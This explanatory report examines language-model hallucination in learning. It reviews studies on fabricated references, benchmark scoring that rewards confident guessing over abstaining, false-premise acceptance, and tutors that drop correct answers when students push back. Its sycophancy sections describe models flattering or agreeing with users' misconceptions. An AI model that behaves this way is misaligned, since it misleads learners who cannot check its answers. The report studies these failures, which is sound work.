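# Hallucination when learning with language models, and why novices catch the fewest errors

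## What hallucination is, and the argument that novices catch the fewest errors

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Examples include invented book titles, wrong dates and subtly mistaken definitions. Hallucinations are a particular problem for learning, because someone who asks a chatbot a question to learn the answer usually cannot tell by reading the answer whether it is right. This leads to the general argument that the less people know about a subject, the fewer of a model's errors in it they catch.

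A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing until it predicts well what comes next. When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow, picks one of the leading candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. According to Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a setting called temperature controls how often the model passes over the most likely token, and human trainers refine the model's predictions after the initial training by judging its outputs. Many chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the text the model continues. The basic loop has no step that checks whether a sentence is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that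 the initial training text also has no labels marking statements as true or false.

### What counts as a hallucination

The definition above is close to OpenAI's. As an example, OpenAI describes researchers asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter definition of hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means that the response does not explicitly express uncertainty. Under this definition, "I am not sure, but maybe 1987" is not a hallucination even if it is wrong, and "I don't know" is an abstention. They draw this distinction because a bare false statement gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited papers from five leading conferences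 with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. Two published hallucination rates may therefore count different things.

Other kinds of error resemble hallucination. In a calculation error, the method is sound but one step gives the wrong number, and anyone who can redo the sum can find the mistake. An outdated fact was true when someone wrote the training text but no longer is. The line between outdated facts and hallucination is blurry, and Kim and colleagues treat missing recent information as one cause of hallucination. All these errors sound equally confident to a reader, but they require different checks. A reader can't catch an invented dissertation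 title by redoing a calculation or looking at a date.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. Their working definition of a belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it toward a false one. To test for lying, they ask a model a question neutrally, ask it again in a situation that rewards a false answer, and compare the two answers. By this definition, a model that faithfully reports a false belief is inaccurate but honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws a similar distinction, but cautions that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true.

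Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) stresses that it need not involve a factual error. For example, groundless praise for a dull essay is sycophantic. Sycophancy overlaps with hallucination when the model affirms a user's false belief.

The word "hallucination" has critics. *Confabulation* (2024) prefers its title term, which clinicians use for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. The Scientific American piece argues for "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to truth, because "hallucination" suggests a failure of normally reliable perception, which a chatbot doesn't have.

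### Three things called confidence

Writers on this subject use "confidence" to mean three things that are easy to confuse. The first is the tone of the text, meaning whether it hedges. The second is the probability that the model assigns to its output, which chatbot users normally never see. This is not quite the probability that the claim is true, because it applies to one wording of a claim that could be worded in many ways. The third is the reader's certainty that the answer is right.

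A language model's answer can sound certain even when it is very unlikely to be true. OpenAI gives the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday and guesses September 10, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The guess can be worded exactly like a well-documented date, and a reader may feel quite sure of it. The model's internal signals can reveal some of the unreliability that the wording doesn't show. Kim and colleagues found that these signals were more informative than the output text about errors that rephrasing the question would not fix.

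Calibration is how closely confidence, stated or felt, matches the frequency of being right. If a learner feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers but only 60 are right, the learner is poorly calibrated.

### Noticing, checking, trusting and relying

In this report, a novice is someone who knows little about the subject they are asking about, whatever they know about other subjects. A law professor, for example, is a novice in organic chemistry. Prior knowledge is what a learner knew about the subject before asking.

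Detection means noticing in any way that an answer is wrong. Verification means deliberately testing an answer against something other than the answer itself, and verification cost is the time, effort and skill this takes. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Of the usable comments, 46% described some form of verification, such as comparing the answer with lecture slides or running the code. The rest described impressions that the answer seemed illogical, too general or long-winded.

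Of the comments about verification, 30% described going back to the same model, for instance by asking again to see whether the answer changed. This is a weak test. Kim and colleagues sort hallucinations by whether any equivalent wording of the question produces the correct answer. If no wording does, asking again can at best expose an inconsistency. If some wording does, the student may get two answers and still need to know which one to believe.

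Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a model's answers will be right. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting an answer or acting on it. A student who distrusts chatbots may still copy from one when an essay is due. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones.

Three quantities make this measurable. Suppose a learner reads 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. The hit rate, the share of wrong answers that the learner rejects, is 60%. The false-rejection rate, the same share for right answers, is 10%. The learner has accepted 85 statements, of which 4 are wrong, so the residual error (the share of wrong statements among those accepted) is 4/85, a little under 5%. In general, if *e* is the model's error rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, then

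residual error = *e*(1 − *h*) / (*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)).

### A beginner and a p-value

The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) uses a trial of a reading app as its running example. A school district randomly divides pupils into two groups, one group uses the app, and all the pupils take the same test. Suppose a beginner in statistics reads that the trial's p-value is 0.03 and asks a chatbot what that means. The chatbot answers that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so there is only a 3% chance that the app makes no difference.

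That is false, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists it first among 25 misinterpretations. To calculate a p-value, a statistician assumes that the null hypothesis (here, that the app makes no difference) and every other assumption of the analysis are correct, then works out the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one. Because this calculation assumes the null hypothesis, its result cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In symbols, the p-value is P(data at least this extreme | null hypothesis), but the beginner has read that it is P(null hypothesis | data).

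A p-value can be very different from the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a jar holds 1,000 coins, one two-headed and the rest fair. Someone draws a coin at random and it lands heads five times in a row. A fair coin does this with probability 1/32, so the p-value for the null hypothesis that the coin is fair is about 0.03. But if every coin in the jar were tossed five times, the 999 fair ones would produce about 31 such runs and the two-headed coin would produce one. The chance that the drawn coin is fair is therefore about 31 in 32, or 97%, whereas the chatbot's definition would put it at 3%.

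The beginner sees nothing odd because the vocabulary and grammar are right, and a probability should be a number between 0 and 1. The sentence also answers the question the beginner was asking. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* says that most researchers, too, want the probability of their hypothesis given the data, which is the inverse of what a p-value gives. The correct interpretation is also harder to read than the wrong one. Greenland and colleagues hold that no interpretation of these statistics is at once "simple, intuitive, correct, and foolproof".

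Chatbots have made this kind of mistake. In a transcript in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XX*, an early version of ChatGPT explained p = .045 as the probability of observing the results obtained if the null hypothesis is true. This leaves out the more extreme results, which the definition also includes. ChatGPT gave the correct definition at the end of the conversation, after the questioner, who knew the correct definition, had pointed out the error.

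### The argument

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Language models sometimes produce falsehoods in the same tone as truths.
2. To catch such a falsehood, a reader needs either knowledge of the subject or a check against something outside the answer.
3. A novice has less of the knowledge and pays more for the check.
4. No other cue, such as the tone of the text, a warning or the reader's own feeling of certainty, makes up the difference.

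Therefore novices catch the fewest errors.

With the p-value, someone who remembers that the calculation starts by assuming the null hypothesis spots the contradiction at once. A beginner can open a textbook, but must then find the right passage and see that it conflicts with the chatbot's sentence, though the two share most of their words. The misreading is common, so a careless search may even turn it up. *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value* notes reports of misinterpretation among professionals with postgraduate training in statistics and epidemiology, so a qualification is an imperfect sign of the knowledge the argument depends on. Familiarity with AI is no substitute for that knowledge. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a reporter covering AI who lost their job for publishing quotes that an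 AI had made up.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that no other cue makes up for novices' lack of knowledge. That claim needs evidence, because novices often know that they are novices and might compensate by being careful. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that fluency (how smooth and assured a text reads, true or not) and an authoritative tone make hallucinations persuasive, but says that this still needs testing. A novice who rejects every answer also catches every error, but learns nothing. The conclusion is therefore only interesting if it compares people who reject correct answers at similar rates, so that it concerns their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

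Shoufan and Esmaeil reach nearly the same argument from their students' reports. Fabricated citations and facts dominated the errors students described. The researchers suspect this is because such errors are easy to check, while flawed reasoning goes unnoticed because it takes expertise to see. That is plausible, but a survey cannot establish it, since people cannot report errors they missed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 14% of participants were unsure whether hallucinations had ever affected them. One participant had noticed none but could not "rule out being affected". Measuring the share of errors people catch requires an experiment in which the researcher knows which answers are wrong.

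People often confuse this argument with two other claims. The first is that models make more errors when answering novices. There is some reason to think so. Shao notes that vague or under-specified prompts can increase hallucination, and Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, found something similar with statistical misreadings like the beginner's. Three older models rejected 97% of these misreadings on average when given the statistical context, and 73% when asked only whether the statement was true. However, novices did not write the prompts, and every statement in the set was false, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored 100%. Beginners also tend to ask about basic and settled matters, and Shao reports that models are more reliable where training data are plentiful and experts agree.

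The other claim is that novices are *harmed* most. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) asserts a version of this claim for sycophancy, on the grounds that novices struggle to ask good questions, filter the results and verify them.

Neither claim follows from the four premises, which concern only the share of errors a reader catches, not how many errors there are or how much harm each one does. Suppose a novice asks only textbook questions, gets 2 wrong answers in 100 and accepts everything. The residual error is 2%. Suppose an expert asks about the edge of the field, gets 20 wrong answers in 100, catches 60% of them and wrongly rejects 10% of the right ones. The expert's residual error is 10%, despite catching a far larger share of the errors. The harm from a missed error also varies. A student who misdefines the p-value may lose a mark and hear the correction in the next class, whereas a medical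 researcher with the same misunderstanding may carry it into a paper on whether a drug works.

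## Why models state falsehoods confidently, and how often they do now

Language models sometimes state falsehoods in the same tone as truths. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper first circulated in September 2025 and appeared in Nature in May 2026, and three of its four authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. They argue that learning to predict text produces errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if the text is error-free, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

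Three chatbots gave wrong answers when asked in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None responded with "I don't know" or a request for context.

### Errors that come from learning to predict text

In pretraining, a developer adjusts a model until it gives high probability to real text. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no falsehoods and may include many examples of someone saying "I don't know". They prove that the model should make errors even then, by comparing writing with an easier task.

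The easier task is a quiz about whether statements are valid. Half of the statements come from the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take this quiz: it accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then

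rate of errors in the model's own text ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes in the quiz) − *V*/*E* − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the quiz. The model can accept an error by giving it a probability above 1/*E*. The quiz shows that error with probability 1/(2*E*), so it turns up in the model's own text at least twice as often as in the quiz. The model can also reject valid statements by giving them too little probability. Suppose the statements it wrongly rejects make up 10% of the training text, and therefore 5% of the quiz. A calibrated model also puts about 10% of its own probability below the cutoff. Nearly all of that goes to errors, because there are only *V* valid statements and each one below the cutoff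 gets at most 1/*E*.

Training should keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cutoff, scaling their probabilities down or up would make it fit the training text better, and training tends to make such simple improvements. *V*/*E* is also small for many kinds of fact. For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones.

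So a model will write falsehoods wherever it would fail the quiz. It does well on spelling, which follows rules, but if it has never seen someone's birthday, it can't work it out from other people's.

To estimate how many errors to expect, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer and nothing else in the text helps to infer it. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

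error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − δ − (a term that shrinks as the training text grows),

where *E* is now the number of wrong answers to a question. For birthdays, 2/*E* is 2/364, or about half a percent. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should therefore get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, or more. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model does about this well, so the bound is close to the best possible.

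Counting facts seen only once goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the log. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many more are probably missing from it, and the model has to invent those. The bound holds even if the model has memorised every birthday it saw. A calibrated model also cannot avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", because it gives that answer only about as often as the training text does.

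The theorem concerns a model fresh from pretraining, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues say that a finished model should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense. The singleton rate also leaves out errors with other causes. For example, models miscount the letters in a word because they process text as tokens rather than letters. Invented references are harder to explain. Most publications are mentioned several times, such as on CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

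### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because of how developers measure progress. They reviewed popular tests of language models and found that the vast majority grade each answer as right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

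Under this grading, a model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so even a random guess at a birthday raises its expected score. Results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and had an error rate of more than three quarters. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

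The classic remedy, familiar from human exams, is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that answers with probability *p* of being right then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive if *p*, the chance of being right, is above *t* and negative if it is below, so answering raises the average score only when *p* exceeds *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. Plain accuracy is the case *t* = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

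No single threshold suits every use, because a made-up expansion of an abbreviation does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rules for wrong answers and abstentions in the question. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do, as students do in exams. They want to add open rubrics to the tests that developers already compete on, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

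They tried this on SimpleQA with four models. As a simple way to reduce hallucination, they had each model answer twice and then judge whether its answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the first one stood, and otherwise the model abstained. The percentages of wrong answers in this table follow from their published scores.

| Model | Right answers, without → with the check | Wrong answers, without → with the check | Score under a stated penalty of 1, without → with the check |
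|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but every model's accuracy fell. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it improved every score under the open rubric.

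Simply stating the penalty also helped. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when the question did. But the models adjusted too little. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them.

This shows that a technique that reduces hallucination can lower a model's accuracy score, but not that developers have rejected such techniques for that reason. That claim assumes that developers build for the tests that get attention, which is plausible but untested here. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A student who asks what a p-value means doesn't add that a wrong answer will lose three points, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric may not do so in the student's chat. Sorting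 answers into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

### How to read a "hallucination rate"

At least one prominent test already penalises wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals, and that a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. This is the rule above with *t* = 0.5. The test is one of nine in the firm's overall index, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so abstaining can improve a model's ranking. The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

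Net scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the test came out in November 2025. About a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 on a version from which the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong, partial and declined answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort (the setting that lets a model reason longest before answering). The firm's page for the test gives 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

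A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total. To get the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, one has to multiply:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

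For Fable 5.1 this is 0.726 × 0.328, or about 24%. At an assumed accuracy of 55%, a rate of 59% means the model answers about 27% of all questions wrongly, and a rate of 4% means about 2%. The true figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is probably below 27%, because its accuracy is probably higher than 55%. Artificial Analysis ranks it second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy, so its accuracy should be at least as high as Fable 5.1's, which was 68% on the current version of the test. At 68% accuracy, a rate of 59% means the model answers 19% of all questions wrongly.

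The difference between models matters to someone who can't tell which answers are wrong. The published scores imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. If a novice accepts every answer, and we ignore the partly right ones, the residual error (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) is 24% with Fable 5.1 and 7% with Carbon, even though Fable 5.1 got more questions right.

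These figures also support part of Kalai and colleagues' account. Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within two months of each other and all rank near the top on overall ability, but their rates range from 4% to 59%. Gaps in knowledge can't explain that difference, since the rate covers only questions the model didn't answer correctly. Much of it must come from how readily each model declines to answer, which developers can influence.

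### Questions like those in a course

The questions in AA-Omniscience are deliberately hard. But a student in a first course mostly asks about material that many textbooks and websites cover, and if the theory is right, a model should seldom invent facts about it.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether coverage affects fabrication within one field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o to write short literature reviews on three mental disorders, each with at least 20 references, then looked up every reference in databases and on publishers' websites. GPT-4o had invented 6% of the references on major depression, but 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, both of which researchers have studied less. Asking for a narrower review, on digital treatments, raised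 the share of invented references for binge eating disorder from 17% to 46%, but made no significant difference across the three disorders together.

The invented references could look convincing. Most had a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles, and 64% of these DOIs led to an unrelated article. Even the real references often contained mistakes, and only 77 of the 176 references were both real and free of errors.

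With only six reviews, one odd output could shift these percentages a good deal. But the gap between depression and the other two disorders is large and in the direction the theory predicts. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and invented references had already become less common before it. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write papers on 42 topics of the kind first-year students get. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18%.

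Errors also occur on thoroughly documented material, even when the model is given the correct answer. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reports on 70 introductory statistics students who took a mock exam online. For each exercise, a 2023 version of GPT-4 received the student's answer and the lecturer's solution and wrote feedback for the student. The researchers read all 2,389 pieces of feedback and found errors in 167 (7%), counting anything that might mislead a first-semester student as an error.

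Most of the errors went to the students who most needed the feedback, those who had answered wrongly. By the study's counts, about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right answers. Thirteen of the 38 exercises had no errors, while two accounted for 64 of the 167. In one of these two, the model kept using a table from an earlier part of the question. In the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable (whether a household has children) as the number of children, and so misinterpreted the regression.

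Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors into two groups by their likely effect on a student. Some are fairly easy to identify. For example, several students wrote that people spend an extra 0.3021 euros on holidays for each extra euro of income, and the feedback told them this was wrong and the answer was 30 cents. Others are hard to identify because the feedback explains a statistical concept fluently but wrongly. In eight cases it confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't. The division is the researchers' judgement and doesn't measure what the students noticed. The argument about novices depends on the second group, because a student who understood the concept well enough to object would hardly need the explanation.

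Models make a more persistent kind of error on physics questions. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of multiple-choice questions from two standard introductory physics tests, partly to collect examples for a survey of engineering students at Duke University. They asked each question 100 times in separate sessions. The model was right in 76% of trials in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism.

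The model averaged 76% in mechanics, but its accuracy varied widely between questions. It answered 11 of the 20 questions correctly in every trial and another 3 in 98 trials out of 100. It never answered 3 of the questions correctly, and on 2 of those it picked the same wrong option all 100 times. It got the remaining 3 right in some trials and wrong in others. In electricity and magnetism, the model always got 11 of the 26 questions right and never got 2 of them right, and on one of those 2 it chose the same wrong option in 87% of trials. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried would miss most such errors, because the two answers would agree.

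The set-up probably affected these results, because the model had to read each question from an image and could reply only with a letter, without writing out its working. The results therefore don't give the error rate for a student who types in a mechanics problem and asks for a full solution, especially if the model is newer.

### Reliability and images in current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The same five passed 86% of the families on average when passing required answering all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

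The first figure better fits a student who asks one question once, and the second better fits one who works through a set of similar exercises over a term. The second student will probably meet an error among questions that the model otherwise answers correctly. In most of the families that a leading model failed, it made errors on only one of the four variants.

These percentages overstate how often models fail on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. The exam is more useful for showing which kinds of question cause failures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook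 solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. Exam questions often vary a standard problem in this way.

The models seldom signalled doubt when they were wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 39% of the questions they got wrong, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Another language model labelled these answers. A second one labelled fewer of them as hedged, but its labels put the companies in the same order. Nobody labelled the right answers, so it is unclear whether these models hedge more often when they are wrong.

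*HumanSightBench* (2026) points to the same weakness with harder images. The best model scored 45% on recognising text in them. Before the comparison included GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed 62% of the counting questions on all three runs.

More reasoning helps much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families it passed fell from 98% to 55%, but the share of visual families fell only from 70% to 67%. So a model's quick answer to a typed problem may be much worse than the answer it gives after reasoning for longer, while a model that misreads a diagram tends to keep misreading it however long it reasons. Smaller and cheaper models do worse on both. On a single try, GPT-6 Luna answered 75% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 69%.

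### Which study questions still bring errors

Errors are probably rare now when a learner types a question about standard course material (definitions, well-known facts and routine calculations) into a leading model and lets it reason. The best evidence is indirect. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98% of the mathematical and algorithmic families in *Humanity's First Exam*, under the strict standard and on questions chosen because at least one model had failed them. But these are short puzzles, and none of the studies above sampled the questions students ask current models. The classroom evidence comes from older models, so its percentages are more likely to be too high than too low for today's best ones.

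Questions that depend on a picture are still risky. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90% of the tests in the visual families and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 62%, and students of physics, anatomy or statistics have many diagrams to ask about. Details that few sources mention, such as specialised references, are also risky, especially with a model that rarely abstains, although a chatbot that searches the web can look them up. The risk is harder to judge for feedback on a learner's own mistaken work, because the only figures are for a model from 2023. Its errors came largely from losing track of the exercise, which better models should do less often, but they affected the students who were already confused.

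The beginner who asked about the p-value would therefore most likely get a correct definition from a leading model today. They would be more likely to get a wrong answer if they uploaded a photo of a graph from the reading-app trial, or asked which earlier studies had tested similar apps on pupils of the same age.

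## Errors that a learner's own question brings on

A beginner who asks a leading model what a p-value means will most likely get a correct definition. But a beginner who has already learned a wrong definition has no reason to ask for one. They will ask a question that assumes the wrong definition, and the model may answer as if that definition were correct. If this happens often, a model makes the most errors on the topics the learner understands least.

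### False premises

Suppose the beginner believes that p = 0.03 means a 3% chance that the reading app makes no difference. A second school district runs the same trial and also gets p = 0.03. The beginner asks, "Two independent trials each found a 3% chance that the app makes no difference. What is the chance overall?" A model that accepts the premise multiplies 0.03 by 0.03 and answers 0.09%. The multiplication is right, but 0.09% is the chance that both trials would give results at least this extreme if the app made no difference, not the chance that the app makes no difference. A good answer would say that neither trial measured that chance and explain what a p-value is, even though the beginner didn't ask.

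*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) measured how often models dispute false claims that users build into their requests. The study used about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appeared in five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article, with citations, supporting the claim. Another language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim. Averaged over the five versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to dispute 26% of the false claims, GPT-5 Mini 32% and GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, 42%. When the user demanded an article, the tested models failed to dispute between 37% and 70% of the false claims.

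These figures probably overstate the risk for a student today. The models date from 2025, students rarely demand articles supporting a claim, and most of the claims come from a game that rewarded players for writing deceptive ones. The averages also include the neutral questions, which have no false premise. The more strongly a request assumed the claim, the more often the models agreed with it, whether or not it was true, and this trend is more informative than the figures themselves.

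Letting the models reason before answering raised their overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points and made their answers more decisive. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two models had supported a false claim, and found that the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. In most of those cases, small mistakes in the supporting evidence then led to a confident conclusion.

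Models differ widely in how readily they reject a bad question. Arena, which runs a public ranking of AI models, describes BullshitBench v2, a test of 100 questions that use real terms from fields such as medicine and physics but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro rejected 48%, and GPT-4o-mini rejected 2%. Three models graded the answers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, and newer models have since replaced all of these. Still, such a wide gap between models of similar ability suggests that training strongly affects how readily they reject these questions. A student's misconception is also harder to spot than nonsense, because it usually makes sense but is false.

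A model can also dispute too much. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most real questions have true premises, and finds that methods for checking premises tend to reject true ones they can't prove. Sathyanathan and colleagues' results include a similar trade-off. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen 3 8B disputed 67% of false claims, up from 55%, but supported only 70% of true claims, down from 77%. Such a model would correct more of a beginner's misconceptions, but would also dispute more of their correct beliefs.

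### Answers that follow the student

A student can steer a model by suggesting an answer. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each question came in one version with no hint and four in which the student either asked whether a particular option was right or wavered between two options. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned only wrong answers and rose by up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right one.

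Both extremes come from GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model. In one case, it gave the correct option, B, a probability of 64% without a hint, but when the student asked about C, it gave C a probability of 99%. The larger models were steadier. The gap between the most helpful and the most harmful hint was about 30 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 8 for GPT-4o. Newer models weren't always better. In 6.2% of cases, GPT-4.1 switched to an option the student had mentioned, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-4o.

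This effect can give two students different error rates on the same questions. GPT-4.1-nano answered 68% of the questions correctly without a hint, which implies about 83% with the most helpful hint and 53% with the most harmful. If one student guesses right 80% of the time and another 30%, and both include their guess whenever they ask, the first would get correct answers about 77% of the time and the second about 62%. With GPT-4o the difference would be only about 4 points. The models had to reply with a single letter, so a hint may have less effect on a current model that reasons before answering.

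A tutor that corrects a mistake may take the correction back when the student objects. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that developers should treat this as a safety failure, because students trust tutors and seldom check what they say. They built a test called EduFrameTrap from 360 misconceptions in six subjects. In each conversation, the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back and the tutor replies again.

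The student pushes back by citing notes or a teacher, by asking not to be told they are wrong, or by bringing in advanced ideas that don't apply. For the p-value, the advanced idea might be that a p-value is the probability of the null hypothesis in a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior (one that favours no value in advance). This is true for some one-sided tests, but it isn't what a p-value means in the beginner's course.

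GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed or blurred the misconception in 14.1% of 4,529 second replies. Their overall rates were almost the same, but GPT-5.2 erred this way most often in response to emotional appeals (18.1%) and appeals to notes or teachers (16.8%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so most often in response to misplaced advanced ideas (17.9%).

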